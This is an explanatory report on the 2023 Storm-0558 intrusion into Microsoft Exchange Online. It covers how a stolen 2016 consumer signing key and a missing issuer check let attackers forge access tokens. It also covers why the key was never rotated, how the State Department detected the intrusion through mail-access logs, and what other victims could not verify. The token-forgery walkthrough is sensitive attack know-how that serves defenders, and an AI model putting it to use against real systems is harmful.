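# The Storm-0558 breach: what a cloud customer can see when its provider fails

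## Cloud tenants, signing keys and the 2023 breach in outline

The Storm-0558 breach was an intrusion in May and June 2023 into Exchange Online, the email service that Microsoft runs for companies and governments. An espionage group with ties to China had obtained one of the secret keys that Microsoft uses to vouch for its users' identities. The group used it to read the mail of 22 organisations, including the US State Department and Commerce Department. The State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft, which had not detected it. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which draws on interviews with 20 organisations, including Microsoft and several of the victims.

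### Providers and tenants

A cloud provider, such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google, runs computing services on its own machines for others to use. A tenant is a customer organisation with its own separate space in the provider's cloud. A ministry's mailboxes and a university's may sit in the same data centre and run on the same software. Each tenant manages its own users, settings and data, while the provider maintains the underlying systems and keeps the tenants apart.

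Security work is divided between tenant and provider in a similar way, under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model. *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency, explains that the division depends on what the tenant rents. A tenant that rents bare infrastructure, such as virtual servers and storage, has to secure the operating system and everything it installs. One that rents a platform for its own programs is responsible for its code and configuration. With finished software such as email, the tenant is responsible only for the settings, access rules and data, and the provider secures everything else, from the hardware to the application. Microsoft tells its customers that they are always responsible for their data, accounts, access management and endpoints (the laptops and phones from which people connect).

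*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), drafted for the US standards agency NIST, gives a more detailed example of how the provider and tenant split responsibilities for hosted software. NIST announced the report's release in September 2026. In this example, the provider is responsible for the buildings, the network, the core identity system, the vaults for secret keys, and issuing and signing the digital passes that let users in. The tenant decides which users may do what, sets up multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and monitors its applications. Both are responsible for incident response and continuous monitoring.

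Many organisations that run their own data centres lack the staff and money to secure every layer of them, as Microsoft points out, and a large provider can take over much of that work. However, the tenant then has few ways of checking how well the provider does it. The NSA says customers may test the defences of their own tenant but usually cannot test the infrastructure beneath it, and advises them to consider third-party assessments instead. Galluzzo and Regenscheid likewise concede that government agencies do not always have the visibility they need into the services they buy.

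A provider-side failure is a security failure in systems that only the provider runs and can repair. Tenant visibility is what a tenant can learn from its own logs and tools, without relying on the provider's account of events.

### How a user signs in

Suppose an official opens her work mailbox in a browser. The mail service redirects the browser to a separate identity system, which looks up the sign-in rules for that mailbox and requires her to prove who she is, typically with a password and a code from her phone. If she succeeds, the identity system issues an access token, a signed digital statement that its holder may act as this user. The browser passes the token to the mail service, which verifies it, applies its own access rules and opens the mailbox. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe roughly this sequence as the general pattern of token-based systems, though details vary by vendor.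 One identity system can serve many applications, so users do not have to prove who they are to each one separately, and the organisation can set its rules in one place.

The verification uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The identity system keeps the signing key secret and publishes the other, the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them. The system computes a signature, in effect a very long number, from the token's text and the signing key, and attaches it to the token. The mail service then runs a second computation on the text, the signature and the public key, which succeeds only if the matching signing key produced that signature for exactly that text. Changing even one character of the token, for instance to alter the user's name, therefore makes the signature invalid.

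A valid signature therefore shows that whoever made the token had the signing key, but not that the identity system issued it. Someone who steals the key can sign a token for any user the key covers, and the service will accept it. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) calls this token forgery. The forger needs neither the official's password nor her phone, because the identity system checks those before it issues a token, and a forged token bypasses that step.

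A service could protect itself by checking every token with the identity system. Galluzzo and Regenscheid call such designs stateful. A central server keeps a record of each session, applications can query it, and an administrator can end a session at once. Engineers generally regard these designs as more secure, but have found them hard to run at large scale, and they seldom work across organisations. Many large services instead use stateless tokens, which carry everything the service needs to make its decision. The service does not query the identity system, so security depends on keeping the signing key secret and checking the token correctly.

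Providers can limit the damage from a stolen key by restricting where services accept it. Microsoft had one identity system for consumer accounts, such as those on Outlook.com, and another for organisations, each with its own signing keys. Each key should have been valid only in its own system, as Microsoft (2023) explained in its first public statement on the breach. Storm-0558 obtained a consumer key that Microsoft had issued in 2016. (The Board calls it the 2016 MSA key, after the Microsoft Services Account system; a plainer name is the 2016 consumer key.) A flaw in Microsoft's checks let tokens signed with this key open organisations' mailboxes as well.

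Attackers had forged sign-in tokens before 2023. Galluzzo and Regenscheid cite the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in December 2020. Attackers took over administrator accounts in Active Directory Federation Services, a Microsoft sign-in product, obtained signing certificates and forged sign-in statements that bypassed multi-factor authentication. Organisations commonly run that product on their own servers, so a victim could search them for signs of the theft. The 2016 consumer key belonged to a system that only Microsoft ran, so tenants could not search it.

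### Records of sign-in and records of access

An audit log is a record of who did what in a cloud service, as far as the provider makes it available to the tenant. A tenant cannot install its own recorder inside the provider's mail servers, so it depends on the events the provider chooses to record and share. NSA's *Manage Cloud Logs for Effective Threat Hunting* (2024) warns that providers may keep critical logs switched off by default, leaving investigators short of information. The tenant's budget is a further limit, since few organisations can afford to store and analyse everything available.

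The NSA's guidance on what to log lists sign-ins and access to data under separate headings. The identity system records a sign-in when a user proves who she is, typically noting the time, the network address and the method she used. The service that holds the data records access, and may show which message someone opened, in which mailbox and through which application. On an ordinary working day, a user signs in and then opens many messages, so for most purposes an administrator might treat the two kinds of record as parts of the same trail.

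Forgery breaks that sequence because the intruder never contacts the identity system. That system therefore records no sign-in, though the mail service still opens messages and can log each one. A tenant that checked only its sign-in records would have found no sign of the intrusion. During their investigation, Microsoft's own analysts found that the credentials used in Exchange Online did not match any tokens in the logs of the identity system for organisations.

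Exchange Online records access to mail in an audit event called MailItemsAccessed, which in 2023 Microsoft supplied only to tenants with a premium licence. The State Department had built its own alerts on this event, and those alerts exposed the intrusion. Access records do not identify intruders, because a forged token names a real user and the mail service treats the request as that user's own. An analyst has to notice that something about the pattern is wrong. The Board found that the State Department's alerts showed activity that could have passed for normal. Galluzzo and Regenscheid observe that many real token compromises could be detected only by analysing account activity and reading cloud logs closely.

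### The breach in outline

Storm-0558, which Microsoft has called Antique Typhoon since August 2024, is an espionage group that has operated since about 2000 and works hours that match the working day in China. Its victims in the 2023 breach included the State Department and the Commerce Department. The State Department conducts US foreign policy, and in June 2023 its staff were preparing for the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing. The Commerce Department handles trade and export controls, and the group read the mail of its secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian US government agencies defend their networks and respond to break-ins. The Cyber Safety Review Board (the Board) was a panel of federal officials and private-sector experts that the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to review major incidents.

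| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2023 | Earliest known access to mailboxes |
| 15–16 June | State Department notices anomalies and contacts Microsoft |
| 19 June | State Department confirms the intrusion |
| 23 June | Microsoft tells the Commerce Department that it is a victim |
| 24–27 June | Microsoft traces the access to forged tokens and disables the 2016 consumer key |
| 11 July | Microsoft discloses the breach |
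| 11 August | Homeland Security announces a review by the Board |
| 6 September | Microsoft publishes an explanation of how the group got the key |
| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft corrects that explanation |
| 20 March 2024 | Date on the Board's report, which finds the breach preventable |
| 2 April 2024 | Homeland Security publishes the report |

Most of these dates come from the Board. Microsoft's September 2023 explanation is *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), and the report's release date comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

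Some dates in the chronology are uncertain. The Board heard that the intrusion may have begun before 15 May, because Microsoft had based its published date on logs with a standard retention of 30 days. The State Department raised the alarm on 16 June, and logs kept for 30 days would then have reached back to 17 May, close to the earliest known access. The late June dates are also puzzling because, in the Board's chronology, Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June but worked out only on or about 26 June that the group was using it.

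According to the Board, the breach affected 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Victims outside the country included four foreign government bodies, three private companies or similar organisations, and four educational institutions. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Besides Raimondo's, it got into the mail of Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China, and Don Bacon, a congressman on the House Armed Services Committee. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board mentions thirteen compromised accounts there, which would average more than 4,000 emails each.

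These numbers are small compared with what the group could have taken. With the key and the flaw together, it could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. Microsoft told the Board it believed the group had held back by choice, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection. The figure of 22 is therefore a much better guide to the group's interests than to the extent of the vulnerability.

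Microsoft had given an earlier figure of "approximately 25 organizations" in July 2023. The later count of 22 also came from Microsoft, in a briefing to the Board, as did the count of personal accounts. The State Department, by contrast, gave the number of its own stolen emails at a press briefing in September 2023. The Board found that, because of the nature of the intrusion, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. Most of the affected organisations therefore had to rely on Microsoft, whose key had let the intruders in, to tell them they had been breached.

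## How a stolen consumer key opened government mailboxes

Storm-0558 could use the 2016 consumer key to make access tokens on its own computers. Microsoft's July 2023 analysis traces the attack from the forged token to the downloaded mail.

### Building and signing the token

Microsoft's access tokens are commonly JSON Web Tokens, lines of text in three parts separated by full stops. The header identifies the signing key, the body holds statements about the user and the token, and the last part is the signature. Microsoft's developer documentation defines the fields. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, which the cloud security company Wiz published ten days after Microsoft disclosed the breach, explains how a forger could fill them in.

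The table shows a simplified token for opening an official's work mailbox. The ministry is imaginary, but the key identifier is the real one.

| Part | Field | Content of the forged token |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Key identifier (`kid`) | 1LTMzakihiRla_8z2BEJVXeWMqo, the 2016 consumer key |
| Body | Issuer (`iss`) | Microsoft's identity system for organisations, on behalf of the ministry's tenant |
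| Body | Tenant (`tid`) | The ministry's tenant number |
| Body | Audience (`aud`) | Outlook on the web, the service that is to accept the token |
| Body | User | The official's email address |
| Signature | | A number computed from the text above with the 2016 consumer key |

The signature is the only difficult part of the token to forge, because nothing in the token's body is secret. The forger needs the official's address and the ministry's tenant number. Microsoft publishes a sign-in document for each tenant, which anyone can look up by the organisation's domain name, and the issuer listed there includes the tenant number.

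Microsoft signs tokens with standard methods such as RS256, which uses the RSA algorithm. For each key, Microsoft publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The signer condenses the token's header and body into a large number h, then computes the signature s = h^d mod n (the remainder after dividing h^d by n). To check the signature, a service computes s^e mod n. If the result equals h, the signature is valid. This calculation uses only the token's text and the key, so the mail service has to check separately whose accounts the key is meant for.

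### From the forged token to the mail

Storm-0558 presented its forged token to Outlook on the web, the browser version of Microsoft's mail program. Investigators use its older name, Outlook Web Access (OWA). The service accepted the token and treated the group as if it were the official.

To fetch messages, the group also needed a token for Exchange Online. It submitted a forged token to GetAccessTokenForResource, the interface Outlook on the web uses to obtain such tokens, and Microsoft's software issued one in return.

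Access tokens expire, usually after 60 to 90 minutes under Microsoft's documented defaults for ordinary applications, though its internal mail tokens may have had a different lifetime. A user's program would normally get a new token from the identity system. Storm-0558 could instead present its previous Exchange token to GetAccessTokenForResource and receive a new one, so a single forgery could support a series of renewals. Microsoft attributed this to a design flaw, separate from the one that let the forged token in. The interface should have accepted only tokens from the identity systems, but it also accepted tokens it had issued itself.

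The group automated the rest with scripts that listed a mailbox's folders, located conversations, and downloaded messages and attachments. The scripts contained the access tokens and could renew them. They sent their requests through proxy servers to conceal the group's location. Some requests carried the identifying text of browsers such as Chrome and Edge. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the group sometimes used servers near its targets, probably to blend in with legitimate traffic.

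Investigators outside Microsoft could test only part of this account. CISA tried to recreate the intrusion but could not forge a token without the stolen key, so it generated its own tokens in Outlook on the web and used them to imitate how the group extracted mail. Forensic work on the group's tools later confirmed that the imitation was accurate except for the forgery. Microsoft also obtained the malware the group used to sign its tokens. Wiz identified the key from public records, but the evidence for the forgery itself still comes mainly from Microsoft.

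Microsoft blocked the attack in stages. On 26 June 2023 Outlook on the web stopped renewing tokens that came from GetAccessTokenForResource. The next day it stopped accepting tokens signed with the stolen key. Microsoft finished replacing the key on 29 June, and on 3 July it blocked any remaining use of the key against affected consumer accounts. Cancelling the key might not have been enough, since the group also held Exchange tokens that Microsoft's software had issued. The Board reports that Microsoft cleared stored data in several systems to invalidate every credential derived from the key.

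The Board says Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but Microsoft's list of fixes has no entry for that day. Wiz found that the key was still in an archived copy of Microsoft's public list from 27 June but had been removed by 5 July. The archived copies fit Microsoft's dates better than the Board's.

### The check that was missing

The mail service should have rejected the forged token because the key that signed it was not valid for the token's issuer. Microsoft places all consumer accounts in one special tenant with its own number. Its published list of public keys labels each key with the issuer for which it may sign. The label on a consumer key names the consumer tenant, and the key is valid only for tokens with exactly that issuer. The label on an organisational key has a blank for the tenant number, which the service fills with the number in the token before comparing the result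 with the token's issuer.

| Check | Result for the forged token |
|---|---|
| Is the key on Microsoft's published list? | Passed |
| Does the signature match the text and the key? | Passed |
| May this key sign for this issuer? | Missing (the token would have failed) |

In the example, the key's label identifies the consumer tenant, but the token's issuer identifies the ministry's tenant. Comparing the two would have exposed the forgery and required only the token and the list. The archived entry that Wiz recovered for the 2016 key includes the consumer tenant's label. Checking the other fields would not have helped, because the forger could fill in the right audience and make the issuer match the tenant number.

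Even if the missing check had been in place, the group could have passed it by naming the consumer tenant as the issuer, but the token would then have been valid only for a consumer account, such as one on Outlook.com. The key was designed to cover those accounts, so the group needed a flaw in the checks only to enter organisations' mailboxes.

### How the check came to be missing

Microsoft traced the problem to September 2018, when it introduced a shared list of public keys for both identity systems because customers wanted applications that accepted both personal and work accounts.

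With the shared list, a valid signature alone no longer confirmed the issuer. Under OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard, each issuer's address leads to a document that gives the location of that issuer's keys. When an application gets a key from that location, a valid signature also confirms the issuer. An application that uses a shared list can verify a signature correctly and still accept a key that belongs to someone else.

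Microsoft's remedy was the issuer label. According to Wiz, comparing the label with the token was Microsoft's own extension to the standard, and application developers had to implement it themselves. In 2018 Microsoft updated its documentation to explain which keys were for which accounts. It also gave developers libraries, or ready-made code, for verifying signatures, but did not add the comparison to them.

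In 2022 Microsoft moved its mail systems to the shared list. Their developers assumed that the libraries did all the validation, so they did not add the missing comparison. From then on, Exchange Online would accept a request for an organisation's mail with a token signed by a consumer key.

*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, 2020), guidance for the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, was published in February 2020, about two years before the mail systems changed lists. It already required this check: if a token states an issuer, an application must confirm that the signing key belongs to that issuer, and otherwise reject the token. The guidance leaves each application to work out which keys belong to which issuer, so a general-purpose library might reasonably have omitted the step. Microsoft had less excuse, because it had designed the shared list, the labels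 and the libraries, and the developers who misunderstood them were working on its own mail system.

This history comes from Microsoft's September 2023 post, which the company later had to correct. The correction changed the account of how the key might have leaked, but not the explanation of the missing check. The Board, which questioned Microsoft directly, also blamed the shared list and the inadequate libraries.

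Microsoft's repairs point to the same cause. In July 2023 it added a check on the signing key's issuer to one of its token libraries, according to release notes quoted in GitHub's *Bump System.IdentityModel.Tokens.Jwt from 6.31.0 to 6.32.0* (2023). Microsoft (2023) described the library changes as an additional layer of defence and told customers they faced no immediate risk because it had already invalidated the stolen key. In its September post, Microsoft acknowledged that the mail system had lacked this check.

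Microsoft suspects that the group took the key in 2021, but the key could not have opened organisations' mail in this way until the mail systems adopted the shared list in 2022. Microsoft does not know when the group discovered that the key would work. It told the Board that the group might have found out by trial and error, and that the group had worked on getting around Microsoft's security measures in test tenants.

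### Why a key from 2016 still worked in 2023

Providers normally replace their signing keys at intervals, a practice known as key rotation. The identity system starts signing with a new key, and the provider later removes the old one from the published list, which makes any stolen copy useless. Microsoft's guidance for developers describes both periodic rotation and immediate replacement in an emergency.

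The 2016 consumer key should have gone through this process in the spring of 2021. Wiz compared archived copies of Microsoft's list and found that one key, present since at least 2016, had disappeared during the clean-up after the breach. Its digital fingerprint matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key. The key's certificate was valid from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021, and the Board learned that Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021.

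The certificate's expiry did not disable the key. Microsoft's documentation describes the published list as the keys currently in use, and applications pick the right one by its identifier. The 2016 key was still on that list in 2023. Since the forged tokens worked, the mail service cannot have enforced the certificate's expiry date.

Microsoft's description of the key as "inactive" can therefore mislead. The company's identity system had stopped signing tokens with the key, but its services still accepted tokens signed with it. Microsoft's July 2023 analysis calls the key inactive and, in the next sentence, counts it among the keys that were active before the incident. Both descriptions make sense if "inactive" refers to signing tokens and "active" to checking them.

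According to the Board, the key remained on the list partly because Microsoft's consumer identity system, designed more than 20 years earlier, relied on staff to replace keys by hand, which they did infrequently. Microsoft had automated rotation in its newer system for organisations and intended to extend the same technology to the consumer system, but had not done so by the time of the intrusion. It postponed the planned retirement of the 2016 key because strengthening the consumer key systems proved unexpectedly difficult. Microsoft then stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after a major cloud outage, also in 2021, that it linked to manual rotation.

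Rotation can interrupt a service because applications keep local copies of the key list. An application with an outdated copy will not recognise a new key and may reject legitimate users. Microsoft's documentation suggests that applications check for changes every 24 hours. The Board does not explain what caused the 2021 outage or whether it happened before or after the 2016 key was due to be retired. The pause in rotation protected Microsoft from another outage of the same kind but left old keys valid indefinitely.

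Microsoft also had no automated alert to tell the responsible teams that a consumer key was too old. The Board concluded that the stolen key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, completed the move to automatic rotation or introduced such alerts. The argument is strongest for rotation, which would have removed the key directly. An alert would have worked only if someone had acted on it. Some staff must already have known that the key was due for retirement, since Microsoft had set a date and then postponed it. Still, a recurring warning might have kept the delay from lasting more than two years.

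### What the forgery left for a tenant to inspect

The group made its tokens outside Microsoft, so a tenant had no sign-in to find. Wiz points out that the Azure portal, Microsoft's management site for cloud customers, would also show no trace of a forged token being issued.

The clearest evidence was the key identifier in the token. Once Microsoft had stopped signing with the 2016 key, any new token with that key's identifier was suspect. Wiz advised companies that ran their own applications on Microsoft's identity system to search their logs for the identifier, but warned that most such logs did not include it. Exchange Online customers could not add it to their logs, because Microsoft ran the application and decided what to record.

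A customer could also have tried to trace each opened message back to a sign-in and look for messages that had none. But the Board found that the logs available to customers did not show how the tokens in this incident were related, which made the tokens hard to track. A customer could see that someone had opened an official's mail but could not tell which sign-in, if any, had led to it.

Microsoft had records of the tokens it had issued and details of the tokens its mail service had accepted. After its analysts recognised the forgery, they could search its consumer and organisational systems for tokens signed with the wrong kind of key. No Microsoft system produces such tokens. Tenants could not run that search on their own mailboxes because they had, at most, records of access to their mail.

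## How the State Department noticed the intrusion

The State Department detected the Storm-0558 intrusion through its mail access records. These records showed which application had opened each message, but not a sign-in or a key identifier. In June 2023, they included an application that did not normally read the department's mail.

### What MailItemsAccessed records

Exchange Online generates a MailItemsAccessed event whenever someone accesses items in a licensed user's mailbox, through any program or type of connection, according to *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), a joint CISA and FBI advisory. An official reading mail in her browser, her phone fetching new messages and a script copying her inbox all produce the same type of event.

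In June 2023 a tenant could see these events only if it paid for Purview Audit (Premium), an auditing product included in Microsoft's G5 licence for government agencies and its E5 licence for other customers. (By January 2025 the event was in the standard tier, and CISA (2025) had issued a guide to using it.)

Microsoft's *Use MailItemsAccessed to investigate compromised accounts* distinguishes two forms of access. A bind is access to an individual message. In a sync, a mail program copies messages to a computer, where someone can read them offline without producing further log events. If an intruder may have synced a mailbox, Microsoft advises investigators to assume the intruder has the whole mailbox.

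A record gives the time, the user's name, the network address, a description of the program and a number identifying each message. It also contains a session number, which helps separate an intruder's actions from the user's own, and one or more application IDs, the codes Microsoft's systems use to tell programs apart.

Exchange Online combines the binds in each two-minute interval into one record with a count, so a script that downloaded 4,000 messages in an hour might leave about 30 records. If a mailbox produces more than 1,000 records in less than 24 hours, the service temporarily stops recording access to it. According to Microsoft, this affects fewer than 1% of mailboxes. A day has only 720 two-minute intervals, so a single program reading continuously would stay below the limit if each interval produced one record. A mailbox open in several programs at once could exceed it.

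Even complete records take work to interpret. Hudak (2024), who has investigated mail break-ins, writes in *MailItemsAccessed Woes* that it is hard to tell what an intruder read. The user's name can also mislead, because a forged token carries the name of the official being impersonated. The security company Red Canary describes a similar difficulty with programs that have their own permission to read mail, because the user field does not always show which program did so. In both cases the application ID may be the better clue.

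### Why a forged token still left a record

The group skipped the sign-in by forging a token, but its scripts still had to request the messages from the mail service, much as Outlook would. Once the service accepted the token, it recorded the access the same way whether the identity system or an intruder had made it.

CISA tested this reasoning by imitating the attack with genuine tokens instead of forged ones. Genuine tokens were a fair substitute because CISA wanted to know whether reading the mail would leave a record, and the reading came after the token check. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, CISA concluded that the group could not have avoided generating MailItemsAccessed data. CISA could therefore detect similar activity in future if it had the relevant logs.

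The conclusion is convincing for the method the group used, particularly since forensic work on the group's tools later matched CISA's imitation. But it is narrower than the phrase "could not avoid" might suggest, because CISA imitated only one way of extracting mail, and a tenant without the premium licence would have seen nothing. The test also could not show whether the forgery itself left traces elsewhere in Microsoft's systems. CISA ran the experiment in a test tenant, and Microsoft told CISA that it had watched.

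### The Big Yellow Taxi alert

A tenant with the log still has to find the suspicious events among an enormous number of ordinary ones. The State Department's security operations centre, the team that monitors its networks for attacks, wrote its own rules for this, including one known internally as Big Yellow Taxi.

According to the Board, the centre listed every application that accessed mailboxes in the department's systems and set up alerts for anomalies. It also compared how applications were using Exchange Online with their usual behaviour. An alert gave the analyst the application's ID, other details about it and some context on the mailboxes involved.

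Suppose a foreign ministry has 400 mailboxes. Over a month, its analysts find that three applications read mail: Outlook on staff computers (A1), the mail app on staff phones (A2) and an archiving program (A3). Real IDs are much longer. The analysts put these three on a list and write a rule that flags any other ID. The next week might look like this:

| Day | Application ID | Mailboxes opened | Result |
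|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A1, A2, A3 | All 400 | No alert |
| Tuesday | B4 | A press officer's | Alert. B4 is a calendar program that the IT office has just approved, so this is a false positive. The analyst adds B4 to the list. |
| Thursday | X9 | One, belonging to an official who is planning the minister's trip abroad | Alert. The analyst does not recognise X9. |
| Friday | X9 | Four, all belonging to members of the six-person team planning the trip | Four more alerts |

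On Thursday, X9 looks much like B4 did on Tuesday, and a busy analyst might dismiss it as another new program. Friday's alerts are harder to dismiss because, if X9 had reached four of the 400 mailboxes at random, the probability that all four belonged to the six-person team would be C(6,4)/C(400,4), or about 1 in 70 million.

The calculation rules out coincidence, but the cause could still be innocent. The team might have installed a travel planner together, so the analyst has to ask the team and the IT office. If nobody can account for X9, an intruder is the most likely explanation, though the analyst still does not know how the intruder got in.

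The list would miss an intruder whose requests carried the ID A1. Comparing a program's current behaviour with its usual behaviour might help. If Outlook normally opens 50 messages a day in a mailbox and suddenly opens 4,000, the change should stand out even though the program is familiar. An intruder who read slowly could probably avoid that alert.

Rules of this kind produce false positives because staff keep adopting new programs. After the breach, the security company Elastic published a rule that flags unfamiliar application IDs. Detection.FYI reproduces it in *M365 Exchange Mailbox Accessed by Unusual Client*. Elastic rates both the rule's severity and its noise as medium.

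### From the first anomaly to confirmation

Politico's John Sakellariadis and Maggie Miller reported in September 2023 that the department had built the Big Yellow Taxi alert about two years earlier, with Microsoft's help, after an analyst saw a possible gap in its defences. The alert had since produced a handful of false alarms. The Cyber Safety Review Board adds that the department based the design of its alerts on three years' experience with unusual mailbox access.

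On Thursday 15 June 2023 the security operations centre detected anomalies in access to the department's mail. The next day an analyst saw several Big Yellow Taxi alerts. The centre rated them as a moderate event, looked into them and contacted Microsoft the same day.

In a profile by Service to America Medals, an award programme for federal employees, Chris DeRusha described what the department saw as "a relatively common anomaly". DeRusha, a former federal chief information security officer who sat on the Board, credited the detection capability the department had built over years and the judgement of Gharun Lacy, its head of cyber security, in acting on the alert. An award profile is bound to be generous, but the alert's moderate rating and the earlier false alarms support the point that someone had to decide to pursue it.

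The investigation ran through a holiday weekend. CISA specialists were already at the department, searching its networks for intruders as part of a routine engagement, and they began to collect data. The department had a limited view of the activity, but it could see whose mailboxes the unfamiliar application had opened. The mailboxes belonged to people supporting the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, which helped the analysts narrow their search. By Monday 19 June, the analysts had established that an intruder had entered six accounts.

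With this rule, the department may have noticed the intrusion within two or three days. On 21 June it told the FBI that the intruder had accessed its official mailboxes between 13 and 20 June. The overall chronology suggests slower detection, because the earliest known access to any victim's mail was on 15 May, a month before the alerts. The department gave its dates early in the investigation, however, and evidence found later could have moved the start date back.

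### What the detection depended on

The department received the events only because it had bought the premium G5 licence. Without them, Big Yellow Taxi would have had no data to analyse. CISA and the FBI wrote in July 2023 that they knew of no other audit log or event that would have detected the activity. They are less likely to have overlooked one because Microsoft, which knew its own logs better than either agency, contributed to their advisory.

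Besides the licence, a customer needed someone to analyse the events. The Board heard that few organisations examined this log in detail, partly because of its volume, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. The State Department had written a rule for the purpose and established what normal activity looked like for comparison. CISA later recommended similar steps to others, advising them to turn on the premium log, put it where security staff can search it and learn what ordinary use looks like.

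Sakellariadis and Miller reported in Politico that other organisations with premium licences had failed to catch the intrusion. The Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had bought the enhanced logging. Both accounts can be true only if very few other victims had it. If Politico is right, at least one victim had the necessary data and missed the intruder, which is direct evidence that the log alone was not enough. If no other victim had the log, the State Department's case was the only real test of it, and we cannot tell from its success how much was due to the data and how much to the skill of the people using it.

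The department also had far more resources than most tenants. It takes in 17 to 20 terabytes of security data a day. *Gharun Lacy Talks State Department Cybersecurity* (Wittes, Lacy and Patja, 2024) puts the staff of Lacy's directorate at about 365 and its budget at around $136 million a year, for a network with more than 77,000 users. The directorate also employs engineers and law-enforcement officers, so these figures overstate the effort that went into watching mail, but a small think tank could hardly have matched a fraction of that effort.

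The analysts' persistence also mattered. They had seen Big Yellow Taxi raise false alarms before, and if they had dismissed these alerts too, the department would have missed the intrusion despite having a complete record of it. Receiving several alerts at once probably made that mistake less likely.

Finally, the group helped the department notice the intrusion by using an unusual application ID. CISA explains that the agency grew suspicious because the ID in the events did not normally access mailboxes there. If the group's requests had carried the ID of a program that staff used every day, the alert for unfamiliar applications would not have gone off.

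It is unclear why the group let an unusual ID appear. Microsoft describes Storm-0558 as keenly aware of its targets' logging policies, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. The group may have been unable to change the ID when using that interface, or it may not have known which applications the department considered normal. It could also have judged the risk small, since few organisations looked at this log closely.

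### What the alert could not show

On 16 June the department knew from the log that an unexpected application was reading its officials' mail. A stolen password, malware on a phone or a program with excessive permissions might have produced similar records, and nothing in them indicated that a Microsoft key had been stolen.

Microsoft's investigators also began with the wrong explanation, assuming that the group was stealing properly issued tokens, most probably with malware on the customer's devices. They suspected forgery only after finding no matching tokens in the identity system's logs, and at first they thought the group was using a stolen key for organisational accounts. Further analysis led them to the consumer key. Microsoft needed its own internal records for the decisive steps, so the department could not have reached the same conclusion by studying its audit log more closely.

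Microsoft did not identify the key until 26 June, ten days after the department's call. The Board reports that the group accessed six more State Department accounts between 21 and 24 June, after the department had confirmed the intrusion. Changing passwords would not have kept the group out, because it was forging its tokens. CISA and the FBI said that every measure to stop this activity was Microsoft's responsibility.

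The department learned of a thirteenth compromised account from evidence outside Microsoft's cloud. On 21 June, after serving legal papers on a US hosting company, the government obtained a copy of the disk from a rented server that the group had used. Analysis of the server later revealed the account. The Board does not explain why the department had not already found it through its alerts. The events may have been missing from the audit log, or the analysts may have overlooked them, but either way the department had not identified all of its compromised accounts from the log.

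The alert from Lacy's team started the response, and Gentry Smith, then director of the department's Diplomatic Security Service, said the intrusion could otherwise have gone undetected for much longer. Service to America Medals credits the team with shutting the attack down in ten days, but the department could not disable the key or repair the mail service's token check, and had to wait for Microsoft to do both.

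Lacy later described this dependence as a general problem. As the government relies more on private vendors, the department's data moves onto networks that the department cannot see into and does not necessarily control. In the interview with Wittes and colleagues, Lacy treated this mainly as a matter of relationships, saying that the department keeps in close contact with Microsoft's incident responders and asks vendors what they can see from their side. Lacy accepted that every vendor will keep some information to itself.

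## What the other victims could not find out

The State Department could compare Microsoft's account of the intrusion with its own mail access records. Most of the other victims had no such records. They learned of the break-in from Microsoft and then had to work out when it began and what the group had taken.

### The Commerce Department

On 23 June 2023, a week after the State Department's call, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that Storm-0558 had been in the department's systems too. Microsoft at first reported that the access and the theft of data took place on 21 June. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, audit logs that Microsoft later supplied showed that the group had first accessed the department's data on 6 June.

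If the intrusion began on 21 June, Microsoft warned the department within two days. If it began on 6 June, the group could have been reading mail for more than two weeks by then, starting nine days before the State Department noticed anything.

The department's security team contacted CISA at once and asked Microsoft for the relevant logs. Microsoft switched on premium logging but could not supply earlier events, because it had not collected them for a customer without the premium licence. Microsoft disabled the stolen key within days of warning the department, so the new logging could have covered only the very end of the group's access.

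Microsoft had other records, since it was able to date the access. It told the department that some of its information came from logs that only its internal teams could use to monitor attackers. The department asked for these logs so that it could make its own assessment, including whether the intrusion had reached its bureaus. Microsoft shared parts of the audit logs for the affected accounts and a list of the group's network addresses. The Board found that gaps in this data kept the department from fully assessing the incident.

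The addresses were useful mainly for ruling out a second break-in, since the department could search its own network for traffic to or from the group's servers. But the group had fetched the mail from Microsoft's servers, and that traffic did not need to cross the department's network. The department would have learned little about the mailboxes from a search that found nothing.

The department also collected the affected users' devices, temporarily suspended their mailboxes, set up rules to detect related activity and passed those rules on to its bureaus. These are reasonable steps against an intruder who has stolen a password or infected a laptop, but they could not have uncovered the forgery, because the group had made the tokens on its own computers.

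### The British investigation

Microsoft notified the first British organisation on 19 June. It initially told the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British public bodies and companies respond to attacks, about three affected accounts. Microsoft later found more victims, and between 4 and 14 July it warned 63 prominent people in Britain whom the group had targeted or compromised.

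None of the British victims had premium logging, so the NCSC could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. Microsoft's initial advice also led the NCSC to suspect, wrongly, that the group was stealing tokens from users' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads, and the agency spent its first two days gathering as many devices as it could.

Microsoft appears to have given this advice in good faith, since its own investigators worked on the same assumption until 26 June. Customers with the premium log would probably not have caught the mistake either, because a stolen token might have left much the same record as a forged one.

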